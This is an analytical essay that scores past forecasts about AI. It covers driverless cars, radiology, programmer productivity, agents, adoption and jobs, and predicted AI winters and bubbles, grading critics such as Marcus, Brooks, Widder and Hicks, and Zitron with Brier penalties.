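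The critics have been less successful at explaining the faults. After GPT-4 came out, Marcus mocked it for failing to understand the word "third" when it miscounted words and letters in sentences. Commenters on LessWrong found that it could correctly give the third digit of the third three-digit prime number. Several of them blamed at least some of the errors on tokens, since a model that doesn't receive text letter by letter can be bad at spelling without being confused about numbers. Marcus had correctly predicted foolish errors, but these probably had little to do with meaning.

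The evidence on physical reasoning is older. In the 2022 rerun, GPT-3 failed all four questions about eating cold soup without a spoon. It also wrote that an astronaut looking towards the Earth from the Moon during a solar eclipse on Earth would see a black disk in place of the Sun. Early in 2024 Marcus noticed that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, got physics wrong. He predicted that these errors would persist, and at the end of the year he reported that they had. But Sora is not a chatbot, and one year is a short test of a claim about what such systems can never learn.

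Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would not be reliable enough to give medical advice. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI tested a later system that asks questions and orders tests in simulated cases. It got the diagnosis wrong in 17% of very hard cases and 20% of more typical emergency cases. Those error rates are worrying but much lower than those of general physicians, who were wrong in 64% and 53% of the same two groups.

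## Predictions that deployments would fail or come late

Rodney Brooks has based most of his forecasts on the observation that a technology can work in a demonstration and still take decades to reach ordinary users. In *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), published on 1 January 2018, he wrote that people tend to underestimate this delay. He promised to review his forecasts every year until 2050, and no other critic's record is as easy to check.

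### The no-earlier-than format

Most of Brooks's entries predict that an event will not happen before a given year, which is marked NET, for "no earlier than". Others predict that an event will happen by a given year, marked BY, and a few have both dates. The label NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050.

Let T be the date of an event, and suppose Brooks is 90% sure of "NET 2032". He then believes that

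P(T < 2032) = 0.1

and he has told readers nothing else. Most of the remaining 90% could fall in 2033 or in the 2090s, and any share of it could belong to "never". If he added "BY 2040", he would be making a claim about P(2032 ≤ T ≤ 2040), which could fail in either direction. A bare NET date fails only if the event comes too early. Someone who had written "NET 2100" beside every event in 2018 would have at least as good a record on these entries as Brooks.

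Brooks is aware of the problem. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), he coloured a prediction green if it was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. He used pale blue for "no earlier than" (NET) predictions that were right but whose events still showed no sign of happening years later. He had already recoloured one of them, about a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars. At that point he counted 14 predictions across all his subjects as right and one as too pessimistic.

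Brooks's BY dates can err in the opposite direction, by being too early, and some have gone badly. He predicted that a major city would close a large area to human drivers by 2031, but in mid-2026 he wrote that this prediction was "in grave danger" because no city had seriously considered such a closure.

### Cars and robots by 2026

In the same mid-2026 post, Brooks retired his long tables. He counted 19 predictions still open, none with a date before 2030. A third of the 18 car entries are about flying cars, electric cars and underground transport, so they have little to do with AI. The table below covers the rest of his "no earlier than" (NET) dates up to 2032 for driverless vehicles and robots.

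| Event | Not before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | Right |
| Such a lane with communicating cars, closer together and faster | 2024 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, in cars that people also drive | 2025 | Right |
| Driverless parcel vehicles in part of a major US city | 2023 | Right |
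| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Right |
| Laboratory robot that takes a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 | Right |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Right |
| Large area of a major city closed to human drivers | 2027 | Brooks called it early |
| Taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Brooks called it early |
| Parcel robots in use | 2028 | Brooks called it early |
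| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Brooks called it early |
| Expensive home robot on sale; dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open |
| Driverless taxis between arbitrary points in a major US city | 2032 | Disputed |

Eight of the dates have passed, and Brooks was right about all eight. If each counts as a 90% forecast, his Brier score is 0.01. However, the entries overlap. A faster version of a driverless lane could not exist without the lane itself, so those two successes should count as one.

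The first taxi entry was the closest call among the eight. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began running cars with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, Arizona, in 2019. Brooks argued that this was not a driverless taxi service in any meaningful sense. His prediction held either way, because it concerned a major city and Chandler is a suburb of Phoenix.

These predictions were harder to make than many predictions that something won't happen, because they contradicted what the car industry was promising. Brooks collected 20 forecasts that senior executives had made by 2017, 18 of them with dates up to 2025. None came true on time, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo after spending $3.6 billion. General Motors suspended its taxi service, Cruise, in late 2023 after one of its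 cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and disbanded Cruise a year later. Brooks had written in January 2023 that Cruise was decades from making a profit.

One entry in his AI table is harder to judge. He predicted that before 2023 no laboratory would demonstrate a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and avoids obvious repeated patterns, and that none would be in use before 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before 2023 began, but it easily lost track of long conversations and had a recognisable style, so his first prediction probably held. By 2024 chatbots could process whole books but still overused certain phrases, so a grader could reasonably mark his second prediction right or wrong.

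### Calling predictions early

Brooks judged several of his predictions before their dates and marked them with asterisks. His early judgments about robots seem likely to hold. For elderly care, he was looking for a robot that could help someone get out of bed, wash and use the toilet, and he knew of no solid demonstration of even one of these. For parcel delivery, he recalled a 2019 film, which he called theatre, in which a humanoid robot climbed out of a van and took a package to a front step but didn't go inside.

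The prediction about taxis in 50 cities was less safe. Brooks reasoned in July 2026 that Waymo would double from five cities to ten that year and could not then quintuple in 2027. By 2 September it was already in 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) counted 15 in August, so sources evidently count cities differently.

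Waymo went from five cities to 14 in eight months, adding just over one a month. To reach 50 by the end of 2027, it would have to add more than two a month for 16 months. That would be hard for a company that stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and whose cars, The Star reported, keep encountering situations they can't handle. Brooks will probably be right, but his stated reason was out of date within weeks, and there was no need to close the question 17 months before its deadline.

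### Waymo and the prediction for 2032

The disputed entry is about a taxi service that lets riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points, even if only within part of a city. In 2018 Brooks added a note saying this is what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis "can do today". In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. The service has grown considerably since then. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

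Brooks has not recorded a failure. Instead, Brooks (2025) introduced the category "hemming and hawing" for events that appear to have happened but depend on people whose work outsiders don't see. In mid-2026 he counted six car dates from 2031 to 2045 as open. The table has seven, so he has probably treated the taxi entry as settled under this category.

Waymo does rely on people. Passengers can call customer agents, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars sent so many confirmation requests at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and stopped Waymos blocked intersections.

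It is unknown how often the cars ask for help on a normal day. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose the rate. It also describes how a Waymo car passed a school bus that had stopped with its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had assured the senator that its cars can reject bad advice.

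The numbers Waymo does publish suggest that humans do a small share of the work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the company's remote staff at about 70 people on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that drive over four million miles a week. That is about 11,760 hours of remote work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that, according to reports, the cars received help every one to two miles. At that rate, each worker would have answered a request every 11 to 21 seconds, which is plausible only if most requests need a single click. His later figure of "every few miles" is easier to believe. The same staffing provides one hour of remote work for about every 34 rides, many more rides than a taxi driver could give in an hour.

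Much of the argument is about the difference between advising a car and driving it. Waymo told Congress that its remote staff had never moved a robotaxi on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The safety engineer Phil Koopman rejects the distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). He writes that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the important question is whether the car and its remote helper are safe together. That is a sensible question for a regulator, but it doesn't settle what Brooks predicted.

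Brooks says that in 2018 everyone took "self-driving" to mean Level 4, at which a car drives itself within a set area and under set conditions without needing a person to take over. He thinks a car that relies on remote help falls short of that. But SAE International, which defines the levels, allows some remote help at Level 4. According to its *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a car that someone drives remotely is Level 3, but a car that receives instructions and carries them out itself is still Level 4. SAE published that clarification three years after Brooks made his forecast, so he may not have had it in mind.

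His own earlier comments are better evidence. In January 2019, long before Waymo's success, he wrote that "driverless" ruled out a human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", so he didn't invent the objection to save his score. But Waymo says its staff don't operate its cars remotely. In January 2023 he also described his 2022 rides with Cruise as "truly driverless", a view he changed after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time.

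Brooks has also applied the rule unevenly. When he closed the prediction about 50 cities, he relaxed his definition to count services in which a remote worker can intervene. He expected the prediction to hold even with this change. His prediction for 2032 failed in 2024 under the same relaxed definition.

He also objects that Waymo chooses where to stop and rarely drops him at his door. On one ride in the summer of 2026, it left him somewhere else even after he had spent over 20 minutes talking to customer support. The complaint is fair, because his prediction specified "arbitrary" locations, but a service that takes people to within about half a block of nearly anywhere in a city is close to what he said was 14 years away.

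If the prediction is about the service passengers get, it failed, with a Brier penalty of 0.81. If it requires a car that never needs human advice, it remains open until the end of 2031 and cannot be scored yet. The 2018 note describes what a taxi service can do for its customers, so the prediction is better judged a failure. Adding it to the eight settled predictions would raise Brooks's Brier score from 0.01 to 0.10, which is still very good.

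Brooks cares about remote staff mostly for economic reasons. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he names the rate of human intervention as the key measure because it will determine profits. Empty cars may affect profits as much. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger.

### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

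Critics have mocked this forecast ever since. Marcus opened his 2022 essay on deep learning with it and observed that "not a single radiologist has been replaced". Brooks wrote in January 2025 that software had not overtaken radiologists in five years or since, and that the world needed more radiologists than ever.

The employment figures support the critics. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, so anyone who followed Hinton's advice in 2016 gave up a well-paid career. Mousa gave several reasons. Software that does well on test images often does worse in a different hospital, regulators and insurers are reluctant to let it work alone, and reading images takes up less than half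 of a radiologist's time. Cheaper and faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

But employment figures don't measure whether radiologists read images better than software does. A hospital may hire more radiologists because it has more patients, however good the software is. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

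A large Swedish trial is more informative about the work itself. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

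Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed, were 12% less common with the software, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that radiologists using the software had 44% less reading work.

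The trial shows that AI can be useful in radiology. The software took over part of the job, since it made the second reader unnecessary for most women. The trial doesn't vindicate Hinton, though, because a radiologist still read every mammogram and the software wasn't tested alone. Screening mammography is also unusually well suited to AI, because it offers millions of similar images and one main question to answer.

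Hinton's five-year forecast failed, with a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence. His ten-year fallback ran out in November 2026, and it also failed if "radiologists" means people who read every kind of scan. Marcus and Brooks were right about jobs, but they made those statements after the five years were up, so neither gets credit here for a forecast.

### Systems that don't do what they are for

Raji, Kumar and colleagues, who are scholars of computing and law rather than STS, made a more general argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). Debates about AI ethics, they wrote, usually assume that a system works, when many systems in use do not perform their stated function at all. They used case studies to list the ways systems fail. Some are given impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others have design faults, break down when conditions change after launch,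 or never had the abilities that the vendor advertised.

In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan. The program missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

Case studies like these show that such failures happen and are sometimes serious, but not how common they are, because nobody compiles the systems that work without incident. Raji and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT, mostly about software that classifies people or predicts what will happen to them. They gave no failure rate or date, so their argument is more a warning than a forecast. Applying it to chatbots and coding assistants requires separate evidence.

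STS scholars have been more cautious still. Michalec quotes Jessica Morley, an expert on health data, who fears that hype will lead Britain's National Health Service in the wrong direction. Morley points out that patient data are spread across hundreds of databases with inconsistent formats and different access rules. This is a good reason to expect delays, but neither Michalec nor Morley says how long they will last.

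### The report that 95% of pilots fail

In the summer of 2025, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at MIT, reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. This gave critics a figure to cite, and it spread quickly as "95% of AI pilots fail".

*The GenAI Divide* drew on interviews with people from 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior managers at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 public announcements of AI projects, none of which was a random sample. To count as a success, a project had to get past the pilot stage and show a measurable effect, with returns assessed about six months later. A tool that saved every employee an hour a week would probably have counted as a failure if nobody had measured the effect.

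The popular version also misstates the result. About 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for particular tasks, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into regular use. The 5% is a share of all organisations, including those that never tried such tools. Among those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. About 40% of organisations reported using general chatbots such as ChatGPT. In over 90% of the companies, employees were using personal chatbot accounts for work, often without permission.

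The report came from a project that develops infrastructure for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), not from critics of AI. The project's team concluded that companies should buy tools that learn from experience. Critics were right to cite the report as a sign that companies were struggling to turn pilots into profits, but it gave them little reason to predict that companies would give up.

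### Programmers who were slower with AI

In July 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR published a much better experiment. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for several years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

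The programmers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. Employees' own estimates of how much time AI saves them may therefore be an unreliable way to evaluate it in the workplace.

The trial included only 16 programmers, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to contribute, and more than half had not used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned readers not to apply the result to other programmers or to later models.

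METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant on its own.

The main difficulty was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. AI presumably helps most on those tasks, so the estimates are probably too low. METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was likely speeding programmers up, but that its data could not show by how much.

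A critic who said in mid-2025 that AI was slowing some expert programmers down was right, but one who predicted that the slowdown would last was probably wrong within a year. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tests on coding and optimisation tasks. Those tests compare a model with a person and don't directly measure how a person performs with a model's help, but the results make a lasting slowdown seem unlikely.

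### The year of the agent

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Marcus, by contrast, predicted in his list for 2025 that agents would be endlessly hyped but far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses.

A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport declared that Altman's vision had not come about. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he reported that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, once spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a menu on a property website. Even Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry was overpredicting and thought "Decade of the Agent" would be a better name.

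Marcus's prediction was right for office work in general, with programming the exception. At a probability of 90%, its penalty is 0.01. Newport accepts that agents such as Claude Code had become impressive at programming, but argues that nothing comparable had appeared for other jobs. A software developer commented on the post that almost everything about the work had changed within a few years. "Very narrow" is a poor description of an occupation with millions of members, but Marcus did allow for exceptions.

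Marcus also told Newport that language models would never be able to deliver on these promises, a much stronger claim than his forecast for 2025. Public models have since reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's measure, which makes "never" look reckless, although the promise of a digital employee for every kind of job is still unfulfilled.

### Adoption, output and jobs in 2026

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, Brooks explains why he expects deployment to be slow. He estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, because companies must reorganise their work around it. His example is Linux, which programmers knew well in the 1990s but Microsoft adopted only in 2012. He says that hardware takes longer, and that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use.

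If use alone counts, chatbots are already an exception to the first of these rules. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks answered that people always think their own time is different. That is a fair warning about human psychology, but it doesn't account for ChatGPT's growth. His better argument is that a company can give all its employees a chatbot in a week but may need many years to change how it operates.

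*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, fits this argument well. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers are impressions, and METR's programmers showed how wrong such impressions can be. The reported effects also come from a period before the strongest agents.

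The gains are easier to see in individual jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and new staff gained the most. The study covers one company and an early model, but it refutes the claim that workplace AI does nothing.

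Call centres are also where job losses should appear first. Newport scorned an educator's report that AI agents could replace 80% of one call centre's employees. In October 2026 the data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

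A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is far from 80%, so Newport's doubts have held up so far. The fall still ended more than ten years of growth. AI may not be the only cause, since the decline began when chatbots were much less capable than today's. In the Philippines, by contrast, which is one of the industry's main centres, the industry association reported about 60,000 additional jobs in call centres and related services in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

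Epoch AI tested models on its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met its standard for employees, which suggests why capable models have replaced so few people. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a company can't rely on one model to check another. Epoch AI is one small research group with unusually demanding work, and a company that needs routine reports might be satisfied with much less.

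## Predictions that investment and expectations would collapse

Since 2018, critics have predicted that investment in AI would collapse, either in another AI winter or in the bursting of a bubble. Companies that gain little from AI may stop buying it, and investors may then stop paying for the next round of models. In a bubble, investors pay far more for companies than future profits can justify, and the bubble bursts when prices drop steeply. A bubble can burst without a winter. In late 2026 share prices fell while spending on data centres was still rising, which supports forecasts of a bubble much more than forecasts of a winter.

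### The winter forecasts of 2018 and 2020

In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, wrote a blog post, *The AI winter is well on its way*. It drew nearly 250,000 views, and VentureBeat republished it. Piekniewski compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to date. He gave no timing more specific than "perhaps sooner rather than later".

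Piekniewski's evidence varied in quality. He argued that image-recognition networks had stopped getting much better even with a hundred times more computing power, and that driverless cars were much further from working than their makers claimed. He also counted tweets by Andrew Ng, a prominent champion of deep learning, who had posted 0.8 times a day in 2016 but only 0.26 times a day in 2018. He took Yann LeCun's move from running research at Facebook to being its chief AI scientist as a hint that large companies were losing interest. Facebook's parent, Meta, planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Piekniewski was right that driverless cars would be late, but the boom that followed was in language models, which his post did not discuss.

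Five months later, in the follow-up *AI winter* (Piekniewski, 2018), he explained that he had not predicted an immediate drop in hype, because hype lags behind what is really happening. He expected the bubble to take "a while" to deflate. That is reasonable, but it means that continued enthusiasm could hardly count as evidence against his prediction. He also wrote that AI had still not solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge, then added a note three days later that OpenAI had solved it.

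By February 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, was treating an AI winter as certain. "Now that a new AI winter is coming", he wrote in *AI and Its New Winter* (Floridi, 2020), people might learn some lessons from the cycle. He used a mild definition of a winter, in which business and the media calm down, investors become more discerning, and journalists move on to another subject. Much of the letter warns against overreacting by throwing out useful technology along with the illusions.

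Neither man was an STS scholar, and neither gave a rule for deciding whether a winter had come. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires annual global investment in AI to fall by at least 50%. By the post's dates, the two earlier winters lasted about six years each, so a winter of that length that began in 2020 would have lasted until 2026. But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were heading for $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of that money goes to AI, and the figures cover only four companies, but spending on this scale rules out a long winter.

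If hedged forecasts count as 60% probabilities and flat ones as 90%, as with the plateau predictions, Piekniewski's penalty is 0.36 for any deadline up to 2025 and Floridi's is 0.81. Floridi does better under his own mild definition, because American newspapers wrote less about AI for a few years after 2019.

### Widder and Hicks on a deflating bubble

The clearest forecast of this kind from STS is *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, a 16 August 2024 essay by David Gray Widder, now at the University of Texas at Austin, and Mar Hicks, a historian of technology at the University of Virginia. Widder and Hicks argued that the bubble was slowly deflating but that its harms would last.

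To explain the harms, they argue from history that companies selling a new technology call it inevitable so that customers will rebuild their offices and habits around it before it works well. IBM did this when it rearranged its customers' workplaces to suit its computers. Once customers have reorganised, even a poor product is hard to remove. This could happen whether or not share prices fall, so the argument about harms doesn't depend on the forecast about the bubble.

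Widder and Hicks saw signs of deflation in a sceptical report from Goldman Sachs and in the investment firm Sequoia Capital's question about where all the revenue was. They added that Amazon and Google were quietly lowering their customers' expectations, and that one company advertised its product as free of language models. They also cited a June 2024 post by Marcus and thanked Alex Hanna for comments on a draft, so their essay and the critiques by Marcus and Hanna are not three independent opinions.

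The essay contains at least five separate claims about the subjects that critics most often raise:

| Subject | Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | Penalty at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuations | The bubble is slowly deflating | Failed | 0.81 |
| Revenue | Revenue doesn't match the spending, with no clear way to fix this | Right so far | 0.01 |
| Hallucinations | They continue, and no clear fix exists | Right | 0.01 |
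| Emissions | The carbon will stay in the air | True in any case | – |
| Labour | Some workers will lose pay or part of their work | Probably right, but too loose to score | – |

The claims about revenue and hallucinations came true because existing problems continued. They were safer predictions than the claim about valuations, the only one that required a trend to reverse.

The essay's summary describes the bubble as "now slowly deflating", so the following months were enough to test it. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, stood at about 17,600 on the day of the essay and set a record in October 2026. On 4 December 2026, after two months of falls, it closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was still 37% higher than on the day of the essay. The best evidence for Widder and Hicks is Oracle, which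 builds data centres for OpenAI. Its shares fell on 4 December to their lowest price in more than three years, erasing all their gains since the essay. But they had first risen sharply, which does not fit a slow deflation from 2024.

Widder and Hicks were right that spending ran far ahead of income. OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, a small fraction of what the large technology companies were spending. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic multiplied its revenue by 12 in 2025 but lost $42 billion that year. Comparing the technology companies' spending with OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is a little unfair, because data centres last for years and also serve other customers. Revenue growing this fast might eventually cover the costs, but nobody has shown that it will.

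Hallucinations have persisted, as Widder and Hicks expected, but their explanation, that models make things up because they are "inherently probabilistic machines", is weak. A system that chooses words by chance can still be right 999 times in 1,000 if it gives the wrong words a low enough probability. The explanation implies that some errors will remain, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how many. Widder and Hicks also wrote that language models often reduce employees' productivity. METR's first trial with programmers supported this a year later, but its second trial suggested the opposite.

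The passages on emissions mostly describe events that had already happened. Microsoft's emissions in 2023 were 30% higher than in 2020, Google no longer claimed to be carbon-neutral, and American plans to retire coal plants had slowed by 40%. The statement about the future, that nobody can unburn this carbon, would be true whatever happened to AI, whereas a forecast of Microsoft's emissions in 2026 could have turned out wrong.

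The concern about emissions has grown because the bubble did not deflate in 2024. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites a JPMorgan projection that companies will build 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from 2026 to 2030. At full load, that capacity would use about 1,070 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of the electricity the United States uses now. The added carbon depends on which power plants supply it, but a deflation in 2024 would have prevented much of it.

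Widder and Hicks expected some workers' wages to stagnate or fall because employers could threaten, "however empty" the threat, to replace them with poor imitations of themselves. Call-centre employment has recently fallen, and many of the workers moved to lower-paid jobs, which fits their wage prediction. But if AI caused that fall, the threat was not empty. Widder and Hicks worried most about illustrators and other creative workers, and the fall in call-centre employment isn't evidence for or against their prediction about that group.

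### Marcus's dates for the collapse

Marcus had been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might prove a financial dud. In June 2024, his post *First sign of GenAI Winter?* linked to a report that seed funding, the money start-ups raise first, had dropped (Marcus, 2024). A reader suggested that the market might be saturated. Seed funding is also a poor guide to the whole industry, since investors can neglect new companies while investing heavily in established ones.

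Two months later, Marcus had just sent WIRED an article predicting that the bubble would collapse in 2025 when he wrote that he had the year wrong. *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* (Marcus, 2024) put the collapse "days or weeks" away, though further down it more cautiously called it "likely before the end of the calendar year".

Generative AI itself would survive the collapse Marcus described, but investors might stop spending at the same rate, and companies worth billions might fold. This description is clear enough to judge, and no such collapse happened in 2024, when OpenAI raised another large round of funding. His withdrawn forecast for 2025 would also have failed.

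After this, Marcus became more careful and gave his prediction about valuations in 2025 only medium confidence. Lichtenberg recounted that Sam Altman himself talked about bubbles at a dinner with reporters after GPT-5 launched that August. In *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, Marcus wrote that it was hard to say, because stock prices depend on unpredictable crowd psychology. That answer can't be scored as a forecast, but it reflected what he knew more accurately than his post from a year earlier.

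In September 2025, Marcus called the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble", and he then predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak. He was right about Oracle, whose shares had fallen about 61% by mid-November 2026, as he noted in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026). For AI as a whole, prices peaked later, and the Nasdaq set its record in October 2026. Marcus himself has described a later peak in enthusiasm. *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026) describes talk in May 2026, "at the peak of tokenmaxxing" (a fashion for using as much AI as possible), of valuing OpenAI at $1 trillion and Anthropic at $2 trillion.

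| Marcus's forecast | Probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024: collapse within days or weeks | 90% | Failed | 0.81 |
| August 2024: collapse "likely" by the end of 2024 | 70% | Failed | 0.49 |
| For 2025: valuations "could well" start to fall | 60% | Failed for the industry, though Oracle fell | 0.36 |
| 2025 will be remembered as the peak | 90% | Failed on share prices | 0.81 |

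The first two rows are different wordings of the same forecast, so they should count only once in a total. The last row is about what people will remember, and historians could still decide that the Oracle deal was the turning point. But someone using the forecast to make decisions will care more about when prices peaked.

### Zitron's forecasts and Luu's review

Ed Zitron argues that models cannot get much better, so AI companies will never earn enough to cover their costs, and that their failure will hurt the large technology companies too. Dan Luu, who had earlier scored futurists' predictions, reviewed Zitron's in 2026 and found that nearly all of those with known outcomes had been wrong.

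Some of the clearest examples are about businesses that already publish their results:

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue rose 22% in 2025, and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (November 2024) | Revenue rose 15% at Google's parent and 17% at Microsoft in 2025 |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot is absurd | Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline |
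| Nobody will realistically buy Cursor, which makes an AI code editor | It sold for $60 billion |

Operating profits also grew in 2025, by 20% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent, Alphabet, and 21% at Microsoft. These figures directly contradict Zitron's argument that the companies were forcing AI on their customers because they had run out of ways to grow, although a company can grow for years before it fails. According to Luu, Zitron based his claim that Facebook was declining on an outside estimate of its traffic that contradicted most other estimates.

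Zitron's confidence made his failed forecasts count more heavily against him. He wrote that someone at Google should lose their job over the Gemini target, and named the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Luu read some of Zitron's wording as a probability of at least 99.9999%. A failed forecast at that level receives the full penalty of 1, and offsetting it would take a great many correct forecasts.

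Zitron's technical forecasts were no more accurate. The forum commenter simianwords collected statements from 2024 in which Zitron saw no sign that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, could do significantly more than it already did. OpenAI released its first reasoning models later that year. Zitron wrote in December 2024 that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. Luu reports that Zitron had admitted limited improvement by mid-2026.

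One of Zitron's 2024 forecasts has held up better. He expected price competition to make it hard for OpenAI to increase its revenue. For two years this looked plainly wrong, since revenue grew enormously. But in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for two months while cheap Chinese models were forcing prices down. Zitron gave no date or amount, so the forecast may still prove partly right.

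Luu's review is good evidence that Zitron made many confident and mistaken forecasts, but its sample is too seriously limited to support a precise failure rate. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without steering it towards right or wrong ones, and then skimmed or read the posts it linked to. Luu removed predictions that were untestable or almost bound to come true. Nobody else independently graded the rest, and Luu, who plainly finds Zitron exasperating, thought the review almost certainly contained several errors. A reader has already corrected one, where Luu mistook a prediction about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5.

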